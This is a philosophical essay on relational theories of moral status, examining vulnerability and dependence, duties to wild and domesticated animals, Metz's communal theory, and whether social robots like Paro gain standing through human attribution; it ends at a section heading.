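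Delon's argument does not depend on Armstrong being right. Even if "vulnerable" names something the goats share, the likelihood that each will come to harm is still relational, and Delon could appeal to that instead. But one of his examples seems wrong. He mentions the Oncomouse, a laboratory mouse that scientists designed to develop cancer, as an animal bred to be vulnerable. A perfect duplicate of the mouse living in a hedgerow instead of a laboratory would be just as prone to tumours.

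A more serious problem is that the goat in the paddock may not be more vulnerable than the wild one. As long as the farmer comes every day, it is safer than a goat on a mountain with wolves and hard winters. If a greater risk of harm were enough to give an animal special status, wild animals would often have it and well-kept pets would not, which is nearly the reverse of what most people believe. Delon usually mentions vulnerability together with dependence, and his examples are children, disabled people and domesticated animals. The relevant relation therefore seems to be dependence on people, who, unlike a mountain, can fail an animal that depends on them.

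### What strangers owe to somebody's cat

A dependent animal usually depends on somebody in particular, and McMahan's impartiality objection is that such ties bind only the people who have them. Delon thinks the objection does not apply to vulnerability, because vulnerability gives *everyone* a reason to protect the vulnerable. His reply about personal ties is more elaborate and starts with the case of parents.

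Like Kittay, Delon argues that parents can hardly do right by their own children unless the wider society supports them. Everyone therefore has a reason to let parents act on their special reasons and to help them do so. He calls this a *second-order* reason because it concerns other reasons, and it is agent-neutral. Similarly, a cat's owner has a special duty to look after it, and other people have some reason not to interfere. If she neglects the cat, she wrongs the cat itself, and outsiders have a reason to prevent this or at least to regret it.

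Only some attachments create reasons of this kind. Delon requires that the partiality be "impartially endorsable", and he thinks friendship and family pass because they help the people in them to flourish. Racial favouritism fails, and so does the disgust that leads people to ignore the interests of a mouse they regard as a pest, when they would name and cherish the same mouse as a pet.

He also denies that attributing status to something is enough to confer it, and he wants to avoid the results in Harman's examples of the mountain and fetuses. His view is therefore relational, but it does not ground status in social attribution. A cat still depends on its owner after the owner stops caring about it, and worshipping a mountain does not make it depend on its worshippers.

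Second-order reasons are common, and most of them have nothing to do with moral status. If a man has promised to drive his friend to hospital, breaking the promise would wrong the friend, and other people have a reason not to hide the man's car keys. The promise therefore creates both a duty to a particular being and a reason for outsiders to respect that duty, which are the two features Delon finds in the care of a pet. Yet the promise does not seem to change the friend's moral status. Delon could reply that only relationships with final value affect status, and that a promise is too slight to count. He would then need to explain why the value of a friendship should alter the friend's status instead of just giving people more reasons to treat him well.

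### Equal status and unequal needs

Moral individualists can explain why the goats should be treated differently without giving them different moral statuses. Suppose a nurse has two patients with the same illness, one of whom speaks no English. He finds an interpreter for her and spends longer at her bedside because she matters as much as the other patient and would get worse care without this extra help. Martin and colleagues similarly describe special protection for vulnerable patients as a means of ensuring that they "receive what is due to everyone".

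Martin extends the idea to animals in *Animal Vulnerability and its Ethical Implications*. She argues that sentience is enough for moral status, and that vulnerability draws attention to those likely to be denied what they are due. On this account, the two goats' hunger matters equally. The farmer has to feed the fenced goat because his fence keeps it from finding food, while the wild goat can feed itself.

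The case of children supports this explanation. A girl has a right to her parents' care. When she grows up, she loses that right and gains the right to vote. She is less vulnerable and people owe her different things, but few would say that her moral status has changed, and it would be perverse to say that it has fallen.

Delon rejects the distinction on which the objection depends. Warren drew it when she wrote that many obligations rest on "situational factors", such as promises and personal relationships, as well as on moral status. Delon replies that "status consists in certain obligations", so obligations do not rest on it. In the 2014 paper he calls moral status "a specification of the obligations" that agents have toward a being. To describe a goat's status is to say what agents must do for it and must not do to it. If agents have different obligations to the two goats, the goats have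 different statuses. He can likewise say that the girl's status has changed without going up or down.

Using "status" this way is coherent, and Warren encourages it by calling moral status a tool for specifying obligations. But it makes Delon's conclusion much easier to accept. An individualist can call the obligations Delon lists the goat's *claims* and keep "status" for how much the goat counts in its own right. She can then agree that the goats have different claims and still hold that they have the same status. McMahan accepts that parents have special reasons to care for their children, so he need not deny that a farmer has special reasons to feed his goat.

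Some of the dispute is about more than wording. An individualist might say that both goats have the same conditional claim, to be fed by anyone who fences them in, and that only one of them meets the condition. That is plausible, but the same method would turn every relational view into a form of individualism. Steinbock's view, for example, could be restated as the claim that a baby and a dog are both entitled to full protection if they are children of moral agents, and that only the baby meets the condition.

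A better test keeps the harm the same and varies only the relation. Suppose a blizzard flattens the fence and traps both goats in one snowdrift, equally cold and hungry. A hiker with no connection to the farmer has time to dig out only one. If the first goat's tie to human beings gives it a stronger claim on him, for its own sake, then the tie adds to how much the goat counts. If both goats have an equal claim on him, the tie mattered before the storm only because it affected which goat was likely to starve.

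Delon's theory gives the hiker little reason to prefer the farmer's goat. Both animals are equally likely to die in the snowdrift, so they no longer differ in vulnerability. The farmer's special duty to his goat gives the hiker a reason not to obstruct him, and perhaps to phone him, but it is hard to see why it should make the goat's death a greater wrong to the goat itself. Vulnerability explains well why agents owe different things to similar beings, but it has not been shown to make one of those beings count for more.

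### Who made the animal dependent

One of the goats is in the snow because the farmer bred it and kept it there, so he cannot as easily choose between them by tossing a coin. The British philosopher Clare Palmer makes this kind of history central to her account of what people owe animals. *Animal Ethics in Context* (Palmer, 2011) introduces the problem with a storm and the floods that follow, and asks whether people must help the wild animals caught in them.

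Palmer (2015) argues in *Against the View That We Are Normally Required to Assist Wild Animals* that people normally need not help wild animals. She assumes that all sentient animals are morally considerable, and holds that people should not harm any of them, wild or tame. But she accepts no general duty to help, because failing to help an animal, unlike harming it, does not make it worse off than it would have been without us. In her view, duties to help come from particular relations and histories. Parents who bring a dependent child into the world take on an obligation to care for it, and so, she argues, do people who deliberately breed dependent animals.

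Palmer uses "truly wild" for animals that people have not selectively bred, trapped or confined, and that still live relatively independently of human contact. She holds that people may dig such an animal out of a snowdrift or save it from a predator, but don't have to. She does not base this on the value of leaving nature alone, or on the fear that interference will backfire. She thinks some interventions, such as vaccinating wild animals against very painful diseases, could reasonably be expected to reduce suffering, but that people who decline to carry them out do nothing wrong.

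This is a theory of special obligation, as Palmer's comparison with parents shows. Parents owe their own children more than they owe other children, without supposing that the others have a lower moral status. Both goats are morally considerable because they can suffer, but even if both were starving in identical conditions, the farmer's past conduct would oblige him to feed only the dependent goat and not the wild one. He would still have a reason to help for the goat's sake, but that reason would depend on his own past conduct, so someone who had never kept goats would not share it.

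It can be hard to say who else is responsible for helping a dependent animal. Palmer asks who has to treat a sick feral cat several generations after somebody abandoned its ancestor. One answer is that people domesticated animals together. O'Brien (2023) explains in *On Our Moral Entanglements with Wild Animals* that Josh Milburn follows Palmer in tying duties to help to relationships, and holds that human beings have collective duties toward domesticated animals because domestication created such a relationship. Every human being would then have some responsibility for the cat, including people who have never owned one. But this would not give every moral agent a reason to help the cat, because the responsibility would still depend on what human beings have done.

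Delon cites Palmer's work as an account of obligations based on vulnerability or dependence, and his broad definition of moral status might include some of these obligations. But Palmer does not need that definition, because her distinction between who counts and who has to help explains why people treat a farm goat and a wild one differently. It also avoids the awkward result that a wild animal in constant danger has a stronger claim than a pet.

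Her denial of any general duty to help is harder to defend. She criticises theories that recognise only rights against harm because they seem to imply that nobody has to rescue a child drowning in a shallow pond. On her own view, people have to help distant strangers because social and economic connections link virtually everyone, benefiting some and causing others to suffer. That may be a good reason to relieve poverty abroad, but it is an odd reason for rescuing the child. A Martian passing the pond would have no such connection to the child, yet it seems wrong to say he would be free to walk on.

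If the child's capacity to suffer and die gives even the Martian a reason to help, the wild goat's capacity to suffer should give people some reason to help it too, though perhaps a weak one that ignorance and the burden of helping often outweigh. *Animals, Relations, and the Laissez-Faire Intuition* (2016) also rejects Palmer's case that we have duties not to harm wild animals but none to assist them. The special obligations she defends could survive this criticism as additions to a general duty, since the farmer would still owe his own goat more than a stranger owes it.

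These obligations may also extend to some wild animals. Palmer (2018), in *Should We Offer Assistance to Both Wild and Domesticated Animals?*, allows that people may have to help wild animals that they have made vulnerable, for instance by destroying their habitat. In the 2015 paper she considers climate change, and thinks that any obligations it creates are probably weaker than a breeder's, because its effects on particular animals are less intentional and harder to identify. If a warming climate dried up the springs on the mountain, people might owe the second goat water because of what they had done, but the goat would matter exactly as much as it did before.

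## A person to whom nobody relates: actual relationships and the capacity for them

Some human beings are almost as cut off from other people as the goat on the mountain. Suppose a village expelled a man years ago. His family is dead, he lives alone in the forest, and villagers who meet him ignore him. A traveller who beat him for fun would clearly wrong him. But if people have moral status because others relate to them or recognise them, he seems to have none. Metz (2011), in *An African Theory of Moral Status*, raises the same problem about hermits and prisoners in solitary confinement, who surely matter for their own sakes.

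This isolation objection refutes only views that make an actual relationship *necessary* for moral status. Someone who thinks sentience and being loved are each enough can say the man has status because he is sentient. Some relations also survive isolation. A baby whose parents abandon her at birth is still the child of moral agents, which is the relation that matters on Steinbock's view. Isolation makes the man in the forest more vulnerable, so on Delon's view it might strengthen his claim to protection. The objection does the most damage to views that require other people to actually care about a being, respond to it or recognise it.

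The American philosopher Nel Noddings came close to such a view in *Caring* (1984), an early statement of the ethics of care. As Metz reads her, a being has moral status only insofar as it does or would respond to someone who cares for it. A person must care for those already in relation with her, but her duty to anyone else depends on whether she wants to, or can, enter into a relation with them. This leaves out starving people abroad whom a donor could easily save but will never meet, and people with dementia who can no longer respond to care. Later versions of the ethics of care, including Noddings's own, usually drop the restriction, but Metz objects that they replace it with nothing as precise.

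Other views ground moral status in recognition by a community. The philosopher Anthony Oyowe compares personhood to money, since paper and ink become currency only when people collectively grant them that status. A review of his book, *What We Talk About When We Talk About Personhood* (Blog of the APA, 2024), objects that he never explains what persons can do that they could not do before the community accepted them. They can act morally and reciprocate without that acceptance. If moral status worked like money, the man in the forest would have none, because no community recognizes him.

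A defender might reply that the villagers *ought* to recognise him. But if they ought to do so because he can suffer or reason, those capacities already give him a claim on them, and in recognising him they only acknowledge it. If they ought to do so because shunning people is bad for the village, their duty is for the village's sake. The defender might instead say that the villagers wronged him when they expelled him, since he was still a member then. That explains why the expulsion was wrong, but not why it would be wrong for the traveller to beat him today. It also doesn't apply to a baby whom nobody ever recognised.

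### Who gets left out

The danger is practical as well as theoretical. In *Ethics and Animals*, Gruen (2011) warns against basing moral claims on such things as popularity, usefulness to others and social prejudice. In a passage Delon quotes, Gruen writes that such relational properties "have a long history of being used to exclude members of 'out' groups".

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2025), in *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*, make the opposite complaint, that criteria such as rationality and sentience also tend to exclude marginalised human groups. They defend a relational view that extends to robots. Mosakas (2024), in *Rights for Intelligent Robots?*, also raises the isolation objection against this view.

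Both complaints have some force, but people wrongly said to lack a capacity can disprove the claim by showing that they have it. When Aristotle claimed that some people could not deliberate, anyone could have refuted him by listening to them. If the villagers say that nobody recognises the man in the forest, their own failure to recognise him makes the claim true. A recognition view therefore lets a community create the fact that justifies its neglect. Intrinsic criteria offer no better protection to people who really lack the required capacity, such as newborn babies on a theory that requires reason.

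Delon replies to Gruen that even if some relational properties are irrelevant, it does not follow that all of them are. This is correct, and popularity is a much worse candidate than dependence for a ground of moral considerability. But a relational view still needs some way to protect people with whom nobody wants a relationship.

### Metz's theory

Metz bases moral status on the capacity for relationships rather than on actual relationships. He draws on ideas prominent, though not universal, in the moral thought of sub-Saharan Africa. One is the saying that a person is a person through other persons, which means that people become fully human by relating well to others. This saying is mainly about virtue. Metz thinks that someone who fails to relate well to others still has moral status, so he needs a different account of status based on the same ideal.

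The ideal is a *communal relationship*, which has two parts. People *identify* with each other when they think of themselves as "we" and cooperate to achieve shared ends. They show *solidarity* when sympathy moves them to help each other for the other's sake. For example, two families have both if they bring in each other's harvest and would do so even if one could not return the favour. Metz says the combination is roughly what English speakers call friendship, or love in a broad sense.

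On his theory, the more capable a being is of such a relationship with normal human beings, the greater its moral status. "Capable" means able in principle, without any change in the being's nature. A being keeps this capacity when it is asleep, drunk or ill, or chooses not to sympathise with anyone. It also keeps the capacity if other people do not know that it exists, have false beliefs about it, or find it frightening or disgusting. So the villagers' shunning does not affect the man's status, and neither would choosing to live as a hermit.

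Metz distinguishes two ways of taking part in a communal relationship. A being can be a *subject* of one if it can identify with others and act for their sake, and an *object* of one if human beings could identify with it and act for its sake, even if it could never respond. Beings that can be both have full moral status, which Metz thinks gives them a dignity. Those that can only be objects have partial status, which varies with how far human beings are able to befriend them. Only large differences count, so if dogs were slightly easier to befriend than cats, the two would still have the same status.

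In a chapter of *African Agrarian Philosophy* (Tosam and Masitera, 2023), Metz explains how these degrees affect what people may do. When urgent interests conflict, those of the being with higher status come first, so it is right to shoot a pig if a person would otherwise starve. But the urgent interests of a being with partial status outweigh the trivial interests of one with full status, so he thinks it is seriously wrong to kill animals just for the taste of their meat.

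A dog has partial moral status on Metz's theory because people can share its goals and look after it for its own sake, though Metz thinks it cannot do the same for them. This may underestimate some animals. Wild honeyguide birds lead people to bees' nests, and both the birds and the people eat what they find. Metz allows that apes may be subjects to a limited extent, and says better evidence could raise their status.

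Metz argues that a tree has no moral status because its life cannot go well or badly for it, so nobody can show solidarity with it. He thinks someone who destroyed a redwood would probably feel guilty about the animals and people affected, but would feel shame rather than guilt about the tree, and he regards guilt as the better sign of moral status. Most of his readers may react this way, but the tribe that worships Mountain X would presumably feel guilty about the mountain.

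### Disabled people and babies

A less comfortable result of the theory is that a human being has only partial status if her cognitive disability is so severe that she cannot identify with others or act for their sake, because she can only be an object of communal relationships. Metz gives her a higher status than an animal with similar mental abilities because he thinks human beings are much more able to include her in a "we", sympathise with her and help her. His evidence is that they do so more often and more intensely.

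Molefe (2017) objects in *A critique of Thad Metz's African theory of moral status* that doing more for someone does not show that she has a higher status, since parents do more for their own children than for other people's. Metz replies that status depends on what human beings *can* do, and that his evidence for this capacity is what they do in general, not what particular people do. But a survey of the institutions where societies used to shut disabled people away and ignore them would have supported a much lower estimate of disabled people's status. Metz can say that the people who ran these institutions were capable of better, but then their conduct was poor evidence of their capacity. The same kind of evidence would also suggest that dogs have a high status, since many people do a great deal for their dogs.

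Metz also argues that disabled human beings are easier for us to befriend than animals are, because their biological, psychological and social nature is more like ours. This weakens his claim that two beings with the same internal properties can differ in status. If people respond more easily to a disabled human being than to an animal because of her face or body, the two did not have the same internal properties. Metz denies that this is prejudice in favour of our species, because a nonhuman with a nature like hers would have the same status. But it would still be odd for how much she matters to depend on her resemblance to other people.

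According to Metz, Samuel and Fayemi (2020) object in *A Critique of Thaddeus Metz's Modal Relational Account of Moral Status* that his theory would support the domination of people with severe disabilities. He answers that these people's urgent interests would outweigh other people's trivial ones, and that they would have stronger protection than any animal. But he accepts that a hospital with only one place should give it to a patient who can relate to others rather than to a patient with no awareness of other people. Anyone who ascribes full moral status to both patients will reject this.

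An abandoned newborn also has nobody who relates to her. She cannot yet be the subject of a relationship, so she seems to have only partial moral status, while the man in the forest has full status. Metz could raise her status by appealing to her potential, but this would also raise the status of early fetuses, and he thinks early abortion is permissible.

He ranks newborns above late fetuses because newborns cry, feed and look people in the eye, whereas fetuses are "cloistered" in a way that makes them much harder to relate to. He says that fetuses are cloistered *by their nature*, but the difference seems to be largely in where they are. If a surgeon delivers a late fetus a few weeks early, people can hold it and look it in the eye at once. The womb then looks more like a prison cell, the kind of obstacle that was not supposed to affect status.

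### A world without human beings

Metz calls a property intrinsic only if it involves no essential connection to any other being, so for him the capacity to relate to human beings is relational. The duplicate test gives a less clear answer. For comparison, salt's solubility in water can't be explained without mentioning water, but it is as intrinsic as a vase's fragility, because a grain of salt in a world without water would still dissolve if some were added.

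Suppose exact duplicates of the man in the forest and a dog existed in a world with nobody else. The man could still sympathise with others and would help a companion if he had one. If people like us arrived, they could befriend both him and the dog. On this reading, both duplicates have the same capacities and status as the originals. The capacity then belongs to the individual as solubility belongs to salt, and mentioning human beings only specifies what it is a capacity *for*.

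On another reading, the capacity depends on which human beings exist and what they are like. Metz suggests that fish have a lower status than many other animals partly because of the dispositions of human nature. If a mutation made everyone permanently unable to feel any sympathy for dogs, dogs would lose some of their status without having changed. This reading makes the theory relational by the duplicate test too, but it also makes dogs' status depend on something that seems to have nothing to do with them.

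Molefe pursues the second reading. He imagines Martians who can form communal relationships with one another but who, for some biological reason, cannot interact with human beings in any way. Metz's theory implies that they have no moral status, although they are much like us. Metz accepts this implication. He argues that if nothing we did could help or harm these Martians, we could not owe them anything, though they might still have final value and even dignity.

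Metz says the same about intelligent beings in a galaxy so far away that we could never affect them. But distance, like the walls of a prisoner's cell, is not part of a being's nature. Suppose an astronaut's ship has drifted beyond the reach of any rescue or radio signal. It seems wrong to say that she lost her moral status when the last signal failed. She matters as much as before, but people can no longer act on that. If Metz discounts contingent obstacles in the prisoner's case, he should discount distance too.

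In Molefe's second case, humans have died out and Martians live on Earth among goats, turtles and pigeons. The Martians could surely have duties to one another and to the animals. Metz concedes this and restricts his theory to what *human* agents owe. One reason is practical, since humans know of no other moral agents. The other comes from the causal theory of reference, according to which a word's meaning depends partly on what its users originally applied it to. "Water", for example, refers to whatever the stuff in rivers and lakes actually is. If Martians applied their word for "wrong" to a different sort of behaviour, it could mean something else, and Metz thinks nobody can say what would have moral status for them.

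The restriction makes the theory consistent but much narrower, because the theory no longer implies that McMahan's Martian has any reason to spare a human baby. The villagers' contempt for the man in the forest does not change what they owe him, but the theory gives a Martian no reason to spare him either.

### Community with us or with anyone

Metz could avoid this by basing status on the capacity for community with *some* being, human or not. Molefe suggests that the Martians may matter because they can relate to one another. In the 2011 paper, Metz considers an intelligent alien that can befriend its own species but not ours. If he could rescue only one, he thinks he would have more reason to save an alien that could befriend us, perhaps because it has a higher moral status. But this preference may reflect only a hope of friendship, and someone from the first alien's species would presumably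 save the first alien instead.

Dropping the reference to human beings would protect anyone who could have a friend of any kind, wherever they were. It would also bring the theory much closer to moral individualism. The ability to care about others would join sentience and autonomy on the individualist's list of capacities, where the capacity that Tannenbaum and Jaworska ascribe to babies already seems to belong.

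If moral status depends on actual relationships, living with other people helps to make someone count, but a person whom they reject is left unprotected. A capacity theory protects that person, but on that theory company adds nothing to his status. Metz asks whether someone who is actually in community with us has a higher status than someone who merely could be, and leaves the question open. If the answer is yes, the man in the forest counts for less than the villagers after all. Oyowe sees a similar tension in Metz's account of human rights, and compares basing individual rights on an ethic that fundamentally values communal goods to trying to eat one's cake and have it.

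Metz can still make social life important to what people owe one another. He holds that, roughly, "one ought to commune with a being because one can". On this view, the villagers should stop shunning the man because he is capable of friendship with them, and solitary confinement is a grave harm because it blocks the capacity that gives a prisoner his dignity. A moral individualist can agree with both claims, because neither the man nor the prisoner needs an actual relationship to count.

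## A social robot: status attributed within a relationship

Paro, a robot in the shape of a baby seal, is in nearly the opposite position to the man in the forest, who is capable of friendship but has no friends. Elderly people stroke it, cuddle it, talk to it as they would to a baby and take care not to drop it, although there is little reason to think it can feel anything. Coeckelbergh (2013) points out in *The Moral Standing of Machines* that most people with robot pets know very well that they are dealing with a machine. If asked whether robots in general have moral status, they would probably say no.

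The philosophers Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel take this behaviour seriously rather than dismissing it as confusion. They hold that moral status arises from how people relate to an entity, not from what the entity is like inside, so even a machine without feelings might have it.

### From failed criteria to relations

Coeckelbergh first set out his argument in 2010. It runs roughly as follows.

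1. Theories that tie moral consideration to a being's own properties, such as sentience or rationality, give none to current robots.
2. Nobody can be certain which properties matter, or whether another being has them.
3. Arguments that protect robots only for the sake of human beings put the reason in the wrong place.
4. So it is better to see moral consideration as something people attribute to an entity within social relations, on the basis of how it appears to them.

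In 2010 Coeckelbergh assumed that no robot was conscious or sentient, and doubted that any was really intelligent. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders had proposed the less demanding criteria of interactivity, autonomy and adaptability. Coeckelbergh replied that young babies are neither very interactive nor very autonomous, and that such criteria overlook the social role these robots play. But excluding robots is a fault in a criterion only if robots ought to be included. Someone who thinks sentience is what matters will say that a sentience criterion is right to exclude Paro.

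Coeckelbergh relies more on the argument from uncertainty. He reduces the usual reasoning about moral status to two premises, that this entity has a certain property and that anything with the property has a certain status. A sceptic can doubt both, because nobody can directly observe another being's capacity to suffer and there is no "Book of Values" to confirm that this capacity is what confers moral status.

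These doubts are reasonable, but they apply to relations too, since people can be wrong about whether a friendship is real or whether it matters. Coeckelbergh sees this and warns that relations could become a new dogma. In practice, people act without certainty, as when a vet who cannot prove that a dog feels pain still gives it an anaesthetic before operating.

The third step concerns arguments like Kant's about cruelty to animals. Someone might say that a man who kicks a robot dog damages his own character or his neighbour's property. Coeckelbergh objected that under both explanations, the reason for moral consideration lies entirely in human beings, when at least part of it should lie in whatever receives the consideration. This is close to the requirement that a being with moral status count for its own sake, and it is a demanding standard for his own proposal.

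Coeckelbergh's proposal still considers the robot's features, but as people experience them in a particular setting. He draws on phenomenology, the branch of philosophy that studies how things appear in experience. Since nobody has access to a robot apart from experience of it, he locates moral significance in the relation between the person and the robot. It follows that nobody can work out what people owe to robots in general. A companion robot in a nursing home might call for some consideration that a welding arm in a factory does not, even if the two are equally intelligent. He expected this consideration to be weaker than human rights.

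### Deciding first and "finding" the reason afterwards

Gunkel's version reverses the usual account of moral decisions, in which people first establish that a being is sentient and then conclude that they should treat it well. According to Gunkel and Coeckelbergh, people have already decided who matters by the time they ask, and they then justify the decision by "finding" the properties that supposedly motivated it. Suppose a boy knocks over a toy robot and immediately apologises to it. When his sister asks why, he says that it looked hurt. On Gunkel's account, he read hurt into the robot because he had already responded to it as someone who could be hurt.

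Gunkel takes this idea partly from the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who held that ethics begins in an encounter, when another person's "face" calls for a response before anyone has worked out what kind of being that person is. Levinas applied this only to human beings, but Gunkel extends it to animals and machines. He also relates the point to David Hume's problem of deriving an *ought* from an *is*. Most moral philosophers start with what a being is and try to derive how people ought to treat it, whereas Gunkel starts with the treatment.

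Gunkel may well be right about the psychology, but the order in which people think of two things does not settle which explains the other. A woman who pulls a toddler's hand away from a hot stove has no time to think about pain, yet pain is still the reason she was right to do it. The philosopher Sven Nyholm, whom Gunkel and Coeckelbergh quote, also concedes that Gunkel is probably right about the order, but maintains that mental properties help to determine how people should treat others.

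Gunkel and Coeckelbergh answer that they never meant to do without properties, only to change their function. This is plausible if it means that people decide, in some sense, which properties matter, but not if it means that people also decide who *has* them. Perhaps pain counts morally because human communities care about it, but a burn would hurt the toddler and not Paro, regardless of what any community decided or how much affection people felt for the robot.

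The two philosophers' views differ slightly. Gunkel wants to open the category of morally significant "others" to machines, and he thinks that the roles robots and AI systems play in society can and should determine their moral and legal standing. Coeckelbergh is less interested in the standing of machines than in what shapes people's judgments before they make them, which includes language, technology and existing social relations. For example, people already take a position on a robot's standing when they call it "she" or "it".

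In the 2013 paper, Coeckelbergh explicitly declines to claim that robots should count as others, and says that whether they appear as others is what is in dispute. He has since added that declarations about moral status help to create it, much as a registrar's words help to marry two people.

### Four things attribution might do

These statements support at least four different claims about attribution, and only one of them clearly conflicts with moral individualism.

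Much of what Gunkel and Coeckelbergh wrote together in 2025 suggests that attribution is the *ground* of moral status. They say that status is "decided and conferred" on the basis of social relationships, not inner properties, and they call the moral status of an AI system "a socially constructed recognition". This is a full social-attribution view, so it has to answer both Harman's argument against conferral and the isolation objection. A defender could reply to the isolation objection that anyone who has to decide how to treat an isolated man thereby enters into a relation with him. But anyone deciding whether to kick a stone enters into the same relation with the stone, so that relation cannot be what makes the man count.

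The claim also undermines some of Gunkel and Coeckelbergh's criticisms. They object that industrial farming turns animals into raw materials, partly through the words people use and partly by keeping people and animals apart. If pigs' status were grounded in how people treat them, pigs on such farms would have little status for the farms to violate. They could reply that the same society is inconsistent because it cherishes its dogs, but this criticism wouldn't apply to a society that treated dogs as raw materials too.

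A second possibility is that properties count only because of attribution. In the terms used for Princess Diana's dress, attribution would be the constitutive ground of moral status, not its supervenience base. There is also good evidence for this reading. Coeckelbergh let people keep using a robot's features as criteria, provided they understood these as "properties-as-they-appear-to-us". As a pragmatist, he also holds that moral status does not belong to an eternal realm of value separate from the facts. On this reading, a dog can still count because it can suffer, and human practice explains why suffering counts.

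This probably would not help Paro. People mostly care about real suffering rather than the appearance of it. Those who rush to help a man screaming on the pavement stop pitying him when they learn that he is rehearsing a play. So if human practice decides which properties matter, people who want to know what they owe Paro still have to ask whether it feels anything.

In other passages, the claim is that people can know moral status only through attribution. Coeckelbergh wants to shift attention from ontology, the study of what things are, to epistemology, the study of what people can know. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh say that people have access only to how a thing appears relative to them. Even if that is true, it implies nothing about what moral status consists in. Astronomers know distant stars only by the light that reaches their telescopes, but that light is not what the stars are made of.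 An individualist can agree that living with a being is often the best way to learn whether it is sentient, as it is for the relatives of some disabled people. Machines are harder to judge in this way, because engineers can copy an animal's behaviour without copying whatever produces it in the animal.

Finally, the theory may only *explain* how people come to ascribe moral status. Coeckelbergh says his approach accounts for the gap between what people believe about robots and how they behave toward them, and addresses "how moral patients are constructed". Gunkel and Coeckelbergh also call for more research on how people make these judgments. They mention some early work, including a 2021 study in which Gabriel Lima and colleagues used AI-generated art to investigate the social-relational standing of AI.

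Pasandi and Pasandi (2026), in *Alignment Is Not Enough*, report that Ladak and colleagues asked 1,163 people in 2024 to judge AI systems with varying features. People granted a system more moral consideration if it had a physical body, helped others, made its own decisions or expressed emotion. Pasandi and Pasandi think this directly supports a relational approach, because participants relied on behaviour and social cues without waiting for proof of consciousness. But all four features describe the machine and what it does, not anyone's relationship with it. Participants may also have treated emotional expression as a sign of emotion, as an individualist would expect. In any case, the experiment tested what leads people to grant a machine moral consideration, so it does not establish whether the machine is entitled to it.

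Coeckelbergh's arguments are mostly about what people can know and how they come to judge. They give reasonable support to the claims about access and explanation, but an individualist can accept both claims, and neither implies that Paro has moral status. For Paro to gain moral status by being attributed it, attribution would have to be the ground of that status, and the arguments from uncertainty do not show that it is.

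### Whose relationship, and for whose sake

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh present their approach as overcoming the human-centred bias of traditional ethics. Sætra (2021), in *Challenging the Neo-Anthropocentric Relational Approach to Robot Rights*, argues that it brings that bias back in a new form. He distinguishes *ethical* anthropocentrism, the view that only human beings matter morally or that they matter far more than anything else, from *axiological* anthropocentrism, the view that things of any kind may matter, but only according to what human beings value. Sætra thinks the relational approach gives up the ethical kind but keeps the axiological kind, because it makes a robot's standing depend entirely on how people perceive and treat it.

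He adds that what happens inside the robot seems to make no difference, so it is unclear whether there is a relationship at all. Ethics of care usually requires a relationship to be mutual in some way. Gunkel had himself criticised another proposal to protect robots for depending on how "we" see things.

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh say that their approach makes people examine their own habits of including and excluding others, and that it need not take humans as the standard. Sætra allows that anthropocentrism is not always bad. Even if people do all the valuing, they can still value things that have nothing to do with people, as the emotivist does in cheering for forests after human extinction. The charge of anthropocentrism is therefore not very damaging if human practice only determines which properties count. It is much more damaging if human attitudes are the ground of a robot's status,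 because a robot that really suffered would then have no claim on anyone if everybody disliked it.

Coeckelbergh's later work makes the human-centred element explicit. He now offers four reasons for giving robots what he calls *indirect* moral standing:

- People who mistreat a robot may show a bad character, or develop one.
- Somebody may be attached to the robot.
- The robot may be a partner in play or in work that people value.
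- People may seriously doubt whether the robot has moral standing.

He says that these reasons depend on the moral standing of human beings, and that he does not see how a robot could have direct standing. This is a change from 2010, when he objected that indirect arguments left out the entity receiving the consideration. The first three reasons put Paro in the same position as a neighbour's car. A nurse should not throw the robot into a bin in front of a resident who loves it, because that would distress the resident.

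The reason from doubt is different, and Coeckelbergh seems to misclassify it. He calls it indirect because the doubt is in the human being. But a man who refuses to smash a robot because it might be able to suffer is acting for the robot's sake, in case it has interests. His doubt makes him careful about the robot's possible suffering. An individualist can share this reason, since it doesn't depend on anybody being fond of the robot.

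#### Two towns and two seals

Critics including Vincent Müller, Kęstutis Mosakas and Anna Puzio have accused the relational approach of relativism. Suppose one town buries its broken companion robots with a ceremony and the next town strips them for parts. If social relations determine moral status, the same model of robot has a status in one town that it lacks in the other, and neither town can be mistaken.

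Gunkel and Coeckelbergh deny that every attribution of status is acceptable. Both towns have standards, which their inhabitants established together and have to keep renewing. Once a community has settled a being's status, that status is a social fact, and no individual can change it at will. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh prefer the term "pluralism", meaning that communities share some norms but interpret them differently.

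This works well enough for funerals, but a caste system is also a social fact, and often a stable one, so stability does not show that a community has got anyone's status right. Coeckelbergh also replies that moral status is a practical problem that people have to resolve in their social situation, and that some solutions are worse than others. Someone still has to say for whom they are worse. If the answer includes the people at the bottom of the caste system, those people already count, whatever the community has decided.

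Sætra also asks how far a relationship with one robot extends. Suppose a resident has grown close to her Paro. If their actual relationship creates responsibilities, she has some toward that robot but none toward an identical one in the next room. This would be partiality like a parent's, and McMahan's objection about strangers applies to it. If it is enough that people *can* form relationships with Paros, every Paro qualifies, but moral status then depends on a capacity, as in Metz's theory, and a capacity is a property.

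Gunkel's emphasis on social roles offers a partial answer. A role is public, so everyone in the nursing home can recognise the resident's Paro as her companion and treat it accordingly. But a Paro still in its box has no such role, and it would be strange if unpacking it gave people a reason to treat it well for its own sake.

#### Large eyes

Sætra makes a more general objection about properties. He calls the relational approach "a camouflaged variety of the properties-based approach", because how people relate to a robot depends on what the robot is like. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reverse the objection, saying that the properties approach has always been camouflaged relationalism, since people project the properties they cite onto beings they already care about.

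Neither conclusion follows, because a relation can depend on properties and still be the ground of a duty. A couple may have married because of each other's kindness and wit, but their duties as spouses come from the marriage. Sætra's point does draw attention to which properties people are responding to. With Paro they include soft fur and large eyes, and hardly anybody thinks that large eyes entitle a being to moral consideration.

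People also become attached to things that nobody designed to inspire attachment. Sætra mentions a child's security blanket and the volleyball that the castaway treats as a companion in the film *Cast Away*. If one person's attachment is enough for moral standing, the volleyball has it. Otherwise, somebody has to decide which relationships count, and by what criteria. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh can exclude the volleyball because one castaway's attachment is not a social practice, but it is harder for them to exclude a product that a whole society loves.

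Sætra observes that designers now give social robots features that encourage people to bond with them, and manufacturers have every reason to do so. If attribution grounds moral status, a company could raise its robot's status by improving the robot's face. It could presumably also lower the status of a rival's robot by making people find it ridiculous.

### Protecting people from their companions

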